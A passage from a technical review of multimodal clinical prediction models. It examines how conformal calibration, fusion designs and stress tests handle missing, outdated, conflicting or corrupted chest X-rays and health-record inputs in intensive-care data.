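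A test of masking used real critical-care data to predict the platelet level of 28,855 trauma patients on arrival from seven tabular features. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true level for more than 90% of patients overall, but for less than 90% of those with nothing missing. Masking raised coverage for that group above the 90% target and shortened the intervals on average. The data are clinical but contain no images, and on average only 7% of values were missing.

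The guarantee for artificial deletion assumes that values are missing completely at random, as when a device fails. Chest X-rays are not missing at random. In the MedFuse data, patients who had one were more likely to have respiratory failure. Deleting their X-rays would produce a calibration group that is sicker than the patients who never needed one, so the threshold might not suit the patients who never needed one. Calibrating on patients who really had no X-ray avoids this assumption. Two modalities give only three patterns of available data, so a large hospital should have enough patients in each to calibrate this way.

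Two papers from August 2026 apply separate thresholds to whole modalities, but neither uses clinical data. Moayedikia combines Dempster's rule with one threshold per availability pattern and compares this with a single threshold on a similar network. The target was 90%.

| Data | Threshold | Coverage, all inputs present | Coverage, something missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (picture, sound) | single | 89.3% | 66.7% |
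| | one per pattern | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentiment (text, sound, video) | single | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| | one per pattern | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| Humour (text, sound, video) | single | 90.2% | 95.1% |
| | one per pattern | 90.7% | 90.1% |

Separate thresholds also kept coverage between 88.1% and 90.7% in each of the seven sentiment patterns and between 87.7% and 92.2% in each of the seven humour patterns.

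The improvement over the single threshold, from 66.7% to 88.9%, probably reflects a mismatch between calibration and test data as well as the benefit of separate thresholds. If the two have the same mix of missing inputs, a single threshold should still reach 90% overall, as in the example of 94% and 78%. Here it reached 74% on digits and 93–94% on the other two datasets, and came close to 90% only for complete inputs. This would make sense if the calibration data consisted largely of complete inputs.

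Prediction sets can also achieve good coverage by including too many labels to be informative. On digits, the sets contained 5.65 of the ten possible digits on average, compared with 1.79 for the single threshold. On humour, a yes-or-no task, the average set contained 1.72 labels, so at least 72% of the sets contained both. A mortality model with the same average would include both survival and death in its sets for most patients.

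Azizi (2026), in *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, measured the effect of missing inputs more directly, because the outcomes were numbers and the prediction intervals therefore had a measurable width. He predicted Swiss rents, second-hand prices, the popularity of pet photographs and people's ages from tabular data combined with text, images or both. In each test he removed the same inputs from every case, then compared the threshold for complete inputs with one recalculated after the removal, with a target coverage of 95%.

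| Data | Inputs removed | Coverage, complete-input threshold | Coverage, matched threshold | Change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | text | 90.7% | 94.2% | +21% |
| Rents | images | 86.6% | 94.2% | +41% |
| Rents | text and images | 79.0% | 94.6% | +71% |
| Prices | text | 93.0% | 95.0% | +13% |
| Pet photographs | images | 93.8% | 95.1% | +14% |
| Ages | text | 95.0% | 95.0% | +1% |
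| Ages | images | 75.9% | 95.3% | +123% |
| Ages | text and images | 75.8% | 95.3% | +125% |

The rows for age match the linear theory well. A photograph of a face is the main evidence for age, so losing it more than doubled the width of the intervals, while losing the text changed almost nothing. A single threshold based on all the incomplete versions together did badly. It covered 99.8% of ages when only the text was missing, with intervals twice as wide as necessary, but only 93.3% when both text and images were missing.

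For an intensive-care model, the corresponding increase in width would show how much a chest X-ray contributes to each prediction, but it cannot be calculated from these datasets. Azizi removed the same inputs from every case, so which inputs were missing did not depend on the patient. His tests therefore do not cover inputs that are missing because of how ill someone is.

### Calibrating by disagreement

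Azizi also uses conflict between modalities to set interval width. He trains a separate predictor for each input and takes the standard deviation of their predictions as a disagreement score $d$. If the X-ray suggests a stay of five days and the record nine, $d$ is 2 days. He then multiplies the usual conformal correction by $\sqrt{1+\gamma d^2}$, choosing $\gamma$ on a separate tuning set. Intervals become wider where the inputs disagree and narrower where they agree, and the overall guarantee still holds.

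Across the four datasets, with three types of predictor and five repetitions, ordinary intervals covered 92.3% of cases in the group with the most disagreement, against a target of 95%. Scaling raised coverage to 93.7%. Giving the group its own threshold raised it to 94.8% but widened the intervals. The improvement is modest, as was the original shortfall, but it supports the idea that disagreement carries information about error. Whether the same holds for X-rays and records would need to be tested.

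Disagreement between inputs cannot show whether any are missing. When only one input is present, its predictions have nothing to differ from, so $d$ is 0, the same value as for perfect agreement. A patient without an X-ray would therefore receive the narrowest correction. Azizi avoids this by applying the scaling only when all inputs are present and using separate thresholds when any are missing.

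The proof for separate thresholds works for any grouping fixed beforehand, so a hospital could also group patients by the age of their latest X-ray. In principle, that would address temporal misalignment, because the timestamps are available before the model makes its prediction.

Corruption is harder to handle because damaged inputs carry no such label. Suppose 2% of patients with both modalities have a corrupted X-ray, and coverage among them is only 50%. Coverage of 90.8% among the others brings the whole group to 90%. The guarantee still holds for the group, which hides the poor coverage among patients with corrupted X-rays. If corruption becomes more common after calibration, for instance as a scanner deteriorates, even the group average can fall below the target. Moayedikia takes a bound from earlier work by Barber and colleagues that limits the loss of coverage to the total variation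 distance between the old and new data (the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event), but a hospital would rarely know that distance.

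## Fusion designs for missing, outdated and conflicting inputs

Software can check whether an X-ray is missing and how old the latest one is, and most fusion designs published since 2022 use this information. Some omit the missing input, some estimate its features from the remaining data, and some pass the patient's data to subnetworks trained for that combination of inputs. A few generate an updated version of an old image. Their developers mostly aimed to improve predictions rather than uncertainty estimates, so the evidence is almost entirely AUROC and AUPRC scores.

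### Leaving inputs out

MedFuse omits a missing X-ray. In the original tests without X-rays, it predicted mortality about as well as a record-only model, but it did worse than one in a later comparison. In *DrFuse*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained several models to recognise 25 diagnoses from the first 48 hours of intensive care and averaged the AUPRC over the diagnoses. Of the 11,914 stays in their test set, 82% had no X-ray. After training only on patients with both inputs, MedFuse scored 0.329 on this set, while a Transformer using the record alone scored 0.374. (A Transformer is a network in which each element of the input can draw on every other through learned weights, called attention.) Training on all patients, including those without X-rays, raised MedFuse to 0.405, still below the record-only model's 0.418. Yao and colleagues describe their MedFuse as using a learned stand-in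 for the missing image, so it may differ slightly from the original.

A network evidently needs to be trained on patients with missing inputs. Modality dropout simulates such patients by deleting a whole input from randomly chosen training patients. In *Medical transformer for multimodal survival prediction in intensive care*, Khader, Kather and colleagues (2023) used it for a different purpose, to make their model, MeTra, rely more on clinical variables. MeTra made little use of these variables when it was trained on them and X-rays together from the start. They therefore trained it first on the clinical variables alone, then added the X-rays but blanked each one with a probability of 30%.

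MeTra cuts the X-ray into 576 squares and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that a Transformer can process. It also makes one token from each clinical variable's 48 hourly values. A final Transformer processes all the tokens together, so the model can use part of the lung image to interpret the oxygen saturation, and vice versa. On the same test split as MedFuse, MeTra reached an AUROC of 0.863 with both inputs, 0.811 with the X-ray alone and 0.785 with the clinical variables alone.

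To test missing data, Khader and colleagues kept the X-ray and deleted between 2 and 14 of the clinical variables, with 100 random selections at each step. The AUROC fell in a nearly straight line, and so did the positive predictive value, the share of patients flagged as likely to die who did die. If the variables largely duplicated one another, deleting the first few would have almost no effect and the steep drop would come at the end. The straight line therefore suggests that each variable adds some information the others lack. The variables may still differ in importance, because the average over random selections would also fall evenly if the consciousness scores accounted for most of the model's performance.

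Some of the loss may come from how the variables were deleted. Khader and colleagues replaced missing variables with zeros, and they warn that this can produce inputs unlike those in the training data. The curve would then reflect both the lost information and the misleading zeros.

MeTra fills gaps in the original data with the patient's most recent measurement or, if there is none, with a preset value. About 14% of the samples had no blood pH measurement, and for these the model received 7.4, a normal result, with no separate signal that the test had not been done. The pH input was therefore the same for a patient who was never tested as for one with a measured pH of 7.4.

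### Reconstructing absent features

A reconstruction depends on the patient, unlike a preset value, which is the same for everyone. *M3Care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early clinical example, estimates the missing modality's features, not the raw image or record, with help from similar patients. For a woman with no X-ray, the model would find patients who resemble her in other respects and use their image features to help estimate hers. Yao and colleagues objected that reconstruction methods of this period either needed prior knowledge or assumed that the modalities were similar, which is a poor assumption for X-rays and blood tests.

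*Multimodal Patient Representation Learning with Missing Modalities and Labels* (Wu, Dadu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MUSE, which represents the data as a graph of patients and modalities. An edge connects each patient to every modality they have, so a missing X-ray is a missing edge, and MUSE does not need to fill in the absent input. Information passes along the edges, so patients who share modalities can influence one another's features. Training also deletes some of the edges and rewards features that stay consistent.

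GLR-MM, published in September 2026, does reconstruct it, in two ways. Sharma, Maheshwari and Manali (2026), in *GLR-MM*, predict death in hospital from five inputs covering the first 24 hours of an ICU stay: diagnoses, clinical notes, laboratory text, a chest X-ray, and a table of physiological measurements. The local branch estimates a missing input's features from the patient's other inputs. The global branch finds about ten similar patients and combines the features of those who have the missing input. Only observed inputs determine who counts as similar, so a reconstruction cannot influence the choice of patients it came from. A learned gate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 then mixes the two estimates:

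$$\hat z=\lambda\,\hat z_{\text{local}}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat z_{\text{global}}.$$

During training, the software hides inputs that are actually available and penalises the squared difference between the reconstruction and the true features.

The cohort contained 9,620 stays from the MIMIC databases, with 1,002 deaths. Sharma and colleagues removed each input at random with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, and compared GLR-MM with their own adaptation of MUSE.

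| Inputs missing, in training and test | AUROC, GLR-MM | AUROC, MUSE | AUPRC of GLR-MM relative to MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.859 | 0.873 | −0.028 |
| 30% | 0.865 | 0.867 | −0.010 |
| 50% | 0.873 | 0.864 | +0.025 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is worthwhile when inputs are severely incomplete. But heavy dropout during training seems to have improved GLR-MM in general, which could explain why its results appear to improve as more data go missing. The version trained with 50% missing was the best even on complete inputs, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.861 for the version trained with 10% missing. It also scored 0.876 when tested with 10% of inputs missing, slightly above the 0.873 that MUSE reached after training at 10%. MUSE's lead at that level could therefore reflect the amount of dropout in training as much as the design.

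The scoring method also makes both models look more robust than they would be on a ward. For each test patient, Sharma and colleagues drew ten random patterns of missing inputs and averaged the ten predictions before calculating the AUROC. At 50% missing, the chance that a given input is absent from all ten patterns is about one in a thousand. The averaged prediction therefore draws on nearly everything known about the patient, whereas any prediction for a real patient without an X-ray has to be made without one.

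Borrowing information from similar patients also added little. With half the inputs missing, the AUROC was 0.871 with both branches and 0.870 with either branch alone. The AUPRC was 0.528 with both, 0.520 with only the local branch and 0.521 with only the global one. These differences were about as large as the variation between training runs. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deleting inputs at random does not reproduce the clinical reasons for missing data, and that they did not test whether the reconstructions are clinically faithful.

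### Routing patients by their available inputs

Routing mixture-of-experts networks contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that chooses a few of them for each patient. *Flex-MoE* (2024) adapts this design to missing data with a "missing modality bank", a table of learned feature vectors. Each row corresponds to a combination of available inputs and each column to a missing input, and the entry replaces the missing input's features. Unlike M3Care's replacement features, the entry depends on which inputs are missing and not on how ill the patient is. The experts first learn from patients with complete data, then specialise in particular combinations of inputs. In the developers' analysis, combinations with more inputs in common tended to have more similar entries, so the bank had learned something about how patterns of missing data relate to each other.

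*MoE-Health*, from August 2025, applies routing to records, notes and chest X-rays. It has one expert for every combination of inputs that occurs in the training data, and each expert trains on patients with that combination before the whole network trains together. A learned vector marks each missing modality as absent. The gate then selects two experts and averages their predictions, weighted by gate score. All 31,088 admissions in the study had a record, which leaves at most four combinations, so every expert could have plenty of patients to learn from. With ten modalities there could be hundreds of combinations, many too rare to train an expert.

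*MoE-Health* reports an AUROC of 0.818 for mortality, compared with 0.806 for the best competing model. For hospital stays longer than seven days, the scores were 0.794 and 0.782. The lead was smaller for readmission, at 0.643 to 0.638. The mortality result is hard to interpret because the paper defines the outcome as death within 48 hours of admission but summarises the record over the same 48 hours. For long stays, adding the X-ray raised the AUROC from 0.770 to 0.781 when the model already used the record, and from 0.785 to 0.794 when it used the record and notes.

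Replacing the learned "absent" vectors with zeros lowered the mortality AUROC from 0.818 to 0.788, which supports the suspicion that zeros harm MeTra. Replacing the specialised experts with generic ones lowered it from 0.818 to 0.735. *MoE-Health* treats this drop of 0.083 as proof that specialisation is essential, but the drop probably overstates what specialisation contributes, because the version with generic experts also scored below plain early fusion (0.790), a much simpler network.

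### DrFuse and the weighting of conflicting inputs

Routing adapts to which inputs are present, but it has no specific mechanism for inputs that contradict each other. Yao and colleagues designed DrFuse to handle both missing and conflicting inputs. They illustrate conflict with two patients. In meningitis, the record may indicate a high risk of death while the X-ray looks normal. In pneumothorax, where air around the lung makes it collapse, the X-ray may be alarming while the record shows only nonspecific symptoms.

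DrFuse assumes that the X-ray and the record share some information and that some appears in only one of them. Each modality has two encoders, one for shared features and one for distinct features. A penalty on the cosine similarity between the two sets of features discourages the encoders from learning the same features.

A second penalty pulls the shared features from the two modalities together. DrFuse treats each shared feature $h$ as the log-odds of an unnamed yes-or-no property of the patient, so the logistic function $\sigma(h)$ converts it to a probability. If the record gives probability $p$, the X-ray gives $q$, and $m$ is their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

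$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is 0 if both modalities give 88%, and 0.33 if one gives 88% and the other 12%. The highest possible value is 0.69.

DrFuse then merges the two shared features by logit pooling, which averages the probabilities and converts the average back to log-odds:

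$$h_{\text{pooled}}=\log\frac{m}{1-m},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}.$$

If the X-ray is missing, the record's shared features replace the pooled ones. This is reasonable if training has succeeded in aligning the two sets, because either set should then be enough on its own.

Under the formula, two features of +2 pool to +2. Features of +2 and −2 pool to 0, and their corresponding probabilities, 88% and 12%, average to 50%. If both encoders output 0, indicating no evidence either way, the pooled feature is also 0, so it cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. If the record gives +2 and there is no X-ray, the pooled feature is +2, the same as if an X-ray had also given +2.

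The last component decides how much each part counts for each diagnosis. DrFuse averages the available features into a summary of the patient, the query $q$, and compares it with keys $K_c$ that it has learned for diagnosis $c$:

$$\alpha_c=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK_c+m}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

The three weights in $\alpha_c$ add up to 1 and apply to the record's distinct features, the shared features and the X-ray's distinct features. Here $d$ is the number of features, and the mask $m$ sets the X-ray's weight to zero when there is no X-ray. To guide the weights, Yao and colleagues train a small classifier on each of the three parts. They penalize the network if one part predicts a patient's diagnosis better than another but does not receive a clearly larger weight.

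DrFuse was tested on 59,344 ICU stays, of which 10,630 had an X-ray. It used the last X-ray from the first 48 hours, which avoids MedFuse's problem of including images taken after the prediction. When trained on all patients and tested on those with both inputs, DrFuse had an average AUPRC of 0.470, compared with 0.435 for the record-only model and 0.434 for MedFuse. On the full test set, where most patients had no X-ray, DrFuse scored 0.419, barely above the record-only model's 0.418.

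The results for single diagnoses show why the weights need to vary. The scores below are AUPRCs for patients with both inputs.

| Diagnosis | X-ray only | Record only | MedFuse | DrFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction disorders | 0.625 | 0.237 | 0.372 | 0.619 |
| Heart failure | 0.593 | 0.509 | 0.597 | 0.629 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.374 | 0.239 | 0.323 | 0.355 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.217 | 0.520 | 0.469 | 0.486 |
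| Shock | 0.342 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.542 |

The X-ray predicts conduction disorders far better than the record does, perhaps because it shows pacemakers. Adding the record weakened that signal in MedFuse, whereas DrFuse kept nearly all of it. But DrFuse scored below the better single modality for 11 of the 25 diagnoses, compared with 14 for MedFuse. The weighting seems to matter more than the shared features when both inputs are present. In models trained on complete pairs, removing the ranking penalty lowered the average AUPRC from 0.450 to 0.438, while removing the alignment and separation penalties lowered it only to 0.446. All these differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, which are about 0.07 to 0.1 wide. Yao and colleagues report that removing the alignment and separation penalties lowered performance more when X-rays were missing.

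DrFuse therefore reweights conflicting inputs without detecting that they conflict. A weight of 0.8 on the X-ray may mean that the record contradicts it, or that the record agrees but is less informative. DrFuse outputs a probability for each diagnosis but no score for disagreement. Such a score could be built from the divergence between the shared features and the gap between the small classifiers' predictions, both of which could be calculated for a new patient. Yao and colleagues use these quantities only in training, where penalizing the divergence also trains the encoders to produce similar shared features. They did not train or test DrFuse on damaged images, so it is unclear whether the model would give a corrupted X-ray less than its usual weight for conduction disorders.

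### Generating an up-to-date X-ray

A later paper by four of the DrFuse researchers, *Addressing Asynchronicity in Clinical Multimodal Fusion via Individualized Chest X-ray Generation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), deals with temporal misalignment. It reports that among MIMIC-CXR patients with a positive finding, over 70% of follow-up X-rays showed changed findings, with a median gap of less than 24 hours. Its model, DDL-CXR, uses the old X-ray and everything recorded since then to generate features for the X-ray the patient might have now.

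The process has three stages.

1. An autoencoder learns to compress an X-ray into 3,136 numbers, $z$, and to restore the image from them. It also learns to predict radiology findings, so that the compressed version keeps medically useful detail.
2. A diffusion model learns to produce the compressed version of a later X-ray. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a real one in many small steps, giving $z_n=\sqrt{a_n}\,z+\sqrt{1-a_n}\,\epsilon$, where $a_n$ shrinks as the noise grows. The network learns to estimate the noise, given the patient's earlier X-ray and the record between the two images. For a new patient it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.
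3. A classifier combines the generated features with the last real X-ray and the record of the first 48 hours to predict death or the 25 diagnoses.

The earlier X-ray supplies the patient's anatomy, and the record supplies the course of the illness. Because the network could copy the old image without using the record, Yao and colleagues add a contrastive penalty. They scramble the record's features with noise and penalize the network unless it estimates the image noise clearly better with the true record than with the scrambled one. They also train the record encoder to predict the findings on the later X-ray.

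In one DDL-CXR example, a patient's lungs were clear on the first X-ray. The next X-ray, taken 34 hours later, after sepsis and a lung injury caused by a transfusion, showed severe consolidation (material filling the air spaces) in both lungs. The image DDL-CXR generated also showed consolidation in both lungs.

The prediction stage used 5,142 stays for training and 1,483 for testing, all at least 48 hours long and with an X-ray. DDL-CXR had a mortality AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.815 for the record alone and 0.817 for an otherwise identical model without the generated features. These gains are small, given standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.009 across five training runs. The AUPRC rose more clearly, from 0.503 without the generated features to 0.523 with them. For the diagnoses, the average AUPRC was 0.470 with DDL-CXR, 0.459 with DrFuse and 0.434 with the record alone.

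The older fusion designs MedFuse (AUROC 0.793) and DrFuse (0.773) predicted mortality less well than the record-only model in this comparison. DrFuse may have done poorly because its attention varies by diagnosis, which is of little use when there is only one outcome. For MedFuse, the timing of the images is a likely reason. Its original tests, like MeTra's, used the last X-ray of the whole stay. MeTra's AUROC from such X-rays alone was 0.811. In the DDL-CXR study, which used the last X-ray available at the time of prediction, the AUROC from the X-ray alone was 0.664. The networks and patients differ, but a gap this large suggests that much of the X-ray's apparent value for predicting death came from images taken later in the illness.

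If DDL-CXR works by correcting for outdated images, it should help most when the X-ray is old. The AUROCs for mortality only partly fit that prediction.

| Age of the last X-ray | Share who died | Record only | MedFuse | DDL-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 12 hours | 16.6% | 0.854 | 0.812 | 0.867 |
| 12–24 hours | 19.0% | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| 24–36 hours | 15.9% | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.753 |
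| 36 hours or more | 9.3% | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.830 |

The gain over the record was largest for the oldest images and next largest for the most recent ones, which need updating least. There was no gain for images between 12 and 36 hours old. The diffusion model had also trained only on pairs of X-rays more than 12 hours apart. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the extra training on how records relate to images, whether or not the generated image is accurate.

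Another comparison supports the same conclusion. When the final classifier did not receive the record, replacing the last real X-ray with the generated one raised the AUROC from 0.664 to 0.707. But the generated image contains information from the record, so this gain doesn't show that the image depicts the lungs correctly. When Yao and colleagues withheld the record from the generator, the full model's AUROC fell to 0.799, lower than with no generated image.

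Yao and colleagues also compared the overall distribution of the generated X-rays with that of the real later ones. On two of three measures, the patients' old X-rays were closer to the real later ones than the generated images were. These measures compare whole collections of images, so they cannot show whether each generated X-ray has the right findings for its patient. Yao and colleagues say that assessment by radiologists would be more informative.

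In *Towards Predicting Temporal Changes in a Patient's Chest X-ray Images*, Kyung, Kim and colleagues (2024) predict the future X-ray for its own sake, not as a step towards predicting death. Their model, EHRXDiff, uses the previous X-ray and events since then, such as prescriptions, laboratory results and procedures. About 80% of consecutive X-rays in their data were taken within two days of each other, and they trained on 101,819 such pairs. In one version, they added artificial pairs in which the "later" X-ray was the earlier one, slightly rotated or rescaled, and the list of events was empty. This trains the model not to show a change in the illness when only the patient's posture has changed, an error that would matter in DDL-CXR too.

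### Marking features as generated

*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) describes a prompt-learning model that explicitly signals to the network that some of its input is artificial. The model combines vital signs and laboratory results with clinical notes but does not use images, so its results are only indirect evidence about X-rays. It uses four types of prompt, each a set of learned numbers that the software adds to the data.

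Generative prompts produce features for a missing modality. If the time-series record is absent, a learned query for each of 48 hourly positions attends to the notes and produces a substitute. Missing-signal prompts then add a marker to each feature showing whether it was observed or generated. Missing-type prompts signal to the whole network which modality is absent, and temporal prompts determine which hours to emphasise in that case.

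The prompt model and DDL-CXR both generate features from the data that remain, but they treat time differently. DDL-CXR is designed to update an old image to the present. The prompt model places irregular measurements and notes on a common hourly timeline and weights each hour, but it doesn't update any of them.

Yang and colleagues tested the model on predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. With only notes available, its AUPRC was 0.585 on MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, compared with 0.561 for the best notes-only model. On MIMIC-IV it was 0.451 against 0.438. The gains with only the time-series record were smaller, at 0.503 against 0.496 and 0.520 against 0.515. With both modalities present, the model scored 0.559, below the 0.577 of the network it was built on, so preparing for missing data lowered its performance when nothing was missing.

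On MIMIC-III notes, removing only the missing-signal prompts, which mark artificial features, lowered the AUPRC from 0.585 to 0.570, and removing only the generative prompts lowered it to 0.560. Marking the artificial features therefore helped the network rank patients. It may not have made the network's predictions less certain, because a marker can change the size of a prediction without making it better calibrated.

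In the paper's case study, the model without prompts wrongly predicted death from the notes of a patient who survived. Adding the generated time series produced the largest drop in predicted risk, and the markers moved the prediction below the threshold. The model had received no vital signs, so the series was computed from the same notes, using patterns learned from other patients. Yang and colleagues say that the series supplied the main complementary evidence, but the model had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

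### Whether generated inputs look too certain

The same reasoning applies to any input reconstructed from a patient's remaining data. The reconstruction can help a network use those data better, but it is not an independent observation, and a fusion rule that treats it as one will be overconfident. In a product of experts, for instance, a generated X-ray would lower the fused variance as much as a real one with the same stated variance, even though it adds no new measurement of the lungs.

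The designs differ in whether the later layers could learn to treat a substitute with caution.

| Design | What replaces or updates the input | Sign that it is not an observation |
|---|---|---|
| MedFuse (original) | nothing | shorter sequence |
| MeTra, for clinical variables | last measurement or a preset value | none |
| GLR-MM | features from other inputs and similar patients | none after reconstruction |
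| Flex-MoE, MoE-Health | learned vectors for missing inputs | the vectors themselves |
| DrFuse | record's shared features | X-ray's distinct features get zero weight |
| DDL-CXR | generated features beside the old X-ray | separate encoder |
| Prompt learning | features generated from the other modality | learned marker |

A separate encoder lets DDL-CXR learn how useful generated images are on average. The encoder does not estimate the reliability of an individual patient's generated image, which might be good after six stable hours but poor after two days of sepsis.

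Suppose that, given her record, a patient's lungs are equally likely to be clear or full of fluid, and that her risk of death is 5% if they are clear and 60% if they are full of fluid. Her overall risk is 32.5%, with an entropy of 0.63. If a generator draws a single plausible image and it shows clear lungs, the model will output a risk of 5% and an entropy of 0.20. A reconstruction trained on squared error, as in GLR-MM, tends towards the average of the image features for the two cases. If the final layer were a logistic function, those averaged features would give a risk of 22% and an entropy of 0.53. Both methods would understate her risk and the uncertainty, and the first prediction might be accepted under an entropy threshold.

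None of the papers on MeTra, GLR-MM, MoE-Health, DrFuse, DDL-CXR or prompt learning measures whether predictions based on generated inputs are as well calibrated as those based on observed ones. They report how well the models rank or classify patients, and sometimes how results vary between training runs. Sharma and colleagues come closest to addressing calibration, listing as future work calibrated uncertainty and a safeguard that prevents reconstruction when there is too little evidence.

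Researchers could run a basic test without a new design by hiding real X-rays, letting the model fill them in, and comparing calibration and entropy for the same patients with the real and the generated features. Diffusion models such as DDL-CXR start from random noise, so repeated runs can produce different images for the same patient. If the generator produced clear and fluid-filled lungs about equally often, averaging the risks from many runs would give the patient above a prediction near 32.5%. The spread between runs would show how much the prediction depended on an X-ray that was never taken.

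## Stress tests that remove or corrupt inputs

In a stress test, researchers take patients with complete inputs and remove or damage some of those inputs in a known way. They can then compare predictions for the same patient before and after the change. Most developers of the fusion designs above tested them with missing inputs, but few tested them with damaged ones. Palo and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their reliability-weighted product of experts and a wide range of competing models.

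### Every combination of missing inputs

The experiments used two datasets derived from the MIMIC databases. In Symile-MIMIC, the task is to recognise an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and 50 laboratory values. The dataset provided 4,232 usable examples for training and 1,918 for testing, and about three quarters of the test examples showed an enlarged heart. In HAIM-MIMIC-MM, the task is to predict death within 48 hours from tabular data, physiological time series, X-rays and clinical text. Its 45,036 observations come from 6,486 patients, and each centres on an X-ray. The models receive features that other networks have extracted, not the images and text themselves.

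Palo and colleagues trained every model five times, with a different random seed each time. They then tested it on every combination of missing inputs, six for Symile and 14 for HAIM. They also trained their own model with such combinations. For HAIM, half of the training examples kept all four inputs and the rest lost one, two or three. An additional "consistency" penalty pulled the prediction from incomplete inputs towards the prediction from complete ones.

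The closest competitor on HAIM was the routing network Flex-MoE.

| HAIM test data | Product of experts | Flex-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all inputs | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| AUROC, inputs missing | 0.798 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, one input corrupted | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| AUPRC, all inputs | 0.243 | 0.294 |
| AUPRC, inputs missing | 0.161 | 0.170 |

With missing inputs, the product of experts had a higher AUROC than Flex-MoE for all five seeds, by an average of 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.029). That interval covers only the variation between training runs. The test set has only 246 observations followed by death, so a different sample of patients could also change the result. Flex-MoE had the higher AUPRC, which means it did better near the top of the risk list, where a hospital would look first.

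The mean AUROC of 0.798 gives all 14 input combinations equal weight. The AUROC was 0.843 with three inputs available, 0.805 with two and 0.743 with one. A ward where X-rays are often missing but vital signs almost never are would need different weights.

On Symile, the results for single combinations are more informative than the average. The table gives AUROCs.

| Inputs available | Product of experts | DrFuse | Flex-MoE |
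|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, ECG and laboratory values | 0.758 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| X-ray and ECG | 0.766 | 0.759 | 0.765 |
| X-ray and laboratory values | 0.728 | 0.704 | 0.716 |
| ECG and laboratory values | 0.685 | 0.715 | 0.688 |
| X-ray | 0.728 | 0.708 | 0.707 |
| ECG | 0.689 | 0.702 | 0.673 |
| Laboratory values | 0.613 | 0.618 | 0.612 |

DrFuse did best whenever the X-ray was missing, and the product of experts did best whenever it was present. All three models did slightly better without the laboratory values than with them, so removing those values does not test robustness on this task.

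All these scores measure ranking. Palo and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). A model that gave every HAIM test observation the same 2.8% risk would score 0.027. The product of experts scored 0.074 with all inputs present, and the best of the 15 models scored 0.060, so all of them did worse than the constant prediction. Training gave extra weight to deaths, which probably inflated the predicted risks, and Palo and colleagues do not treat the score as a measure of calibration. But entropy calculated from inflated risks would also be misleading. They did not test whether the model's predictions became suitably less certain when inputs were missing.

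### Training on incomplete inputs

To find out which component helped, Palo and colleagues ran an ablation, in which they trained versions of the model with some parts left out. The scores below are AUROCs for validation patients, averaged over the incomplete combinations.

| Version | Symile | HAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of features | 0.721 | 0.779 |
| Plain product of experts | 0.712 | 0.786 |
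| with reliability weights | 0.719 | 0.788 |
| with incomplete training inputs | 0.720 | 0.812 |
| with incomplete training inputs and weights | 0.713 | 0.810 |
| with incomplete training inputs and consistency | 0.720 | 0.810 |
| with all three | 0.721 | 0.825 |

On HAIM, the full model improved on the plain product by 0.039, and 0.026 of that gain came from training on incomplete inputs alone. MedFuse also improved when its training data included patients without X-rays.

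It is less clear how much the reliability weights contributed. They added 0.015 when the model already had the consistency penalty and training on incomplete inputs. Without the penalty they made almost no difference, adding 0.002 to the plain product and subtracting 0.003 from the version trained on incomplete inputs. On Symile, the full model only matched the plain average of features, which had none of the three components.

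The HAIM validation scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team used the validation patients to decide when to stop training. With all inputs present, the full model scored 0.909 on the validation patients and 0.869 on the test patients.

### Damaging one input at a time

A missing X-ray automatically drops out of the product, but a damaged one stays in unless its weight falls. For Symile, Palo and colleagues blurred the X-rays, added noise to both the X-rays and the ECGs, and mixed the laboratory values with random numbers, which replaced the original values entirely at the severe level. For HAIM, they deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of one modality's features and added noise to the rest. None of the models had been trained on these kinds of damage.

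The table shows results for the product of experts on Symile. The fusion formula uses the effective precision, which is each expert's precision multiplied by its weight. The weights and precisions come from one trained model, and the AUROCs are averages over five.

| Damaged input | Severity | Reliability weight | Effective precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | X-ray 0.554, ECG 0.447, laboratory 0.366 | 0.566, 0.123, 0.140 | 0.758 |
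| X-ray | mild | 0.560 | 0.571 | 0.758 |
| | moderate | 0.565 | 0.576 | 0.757 |
| | severe | 0.570 | 0.590 | 0.757 |
| ECG | mild | 0.396 | 0.112 | 0.758 |
| | moderate | 0.357 | 0.108 | 0.755 |
| | severe | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.745 |
| Laboratory values | mild | 0.304 | 0.113 | 0.765 |
| | moderate | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.768 |
| | severe | 0.107 | 0.027 | 0.769 |

Blurring the X-ray barely changed its weight, which was probably the right response for this task. Removing the X-ray lowered the AUROC to 0.685, so the model depended on it, but blurring it had almost no effect. The outline of an enlarged heart is large enough to survive averaging over squares of 13 pixels in an image 320 pixels wide. The same blur might hide a small pneumothorax, and in that case the weight should change.

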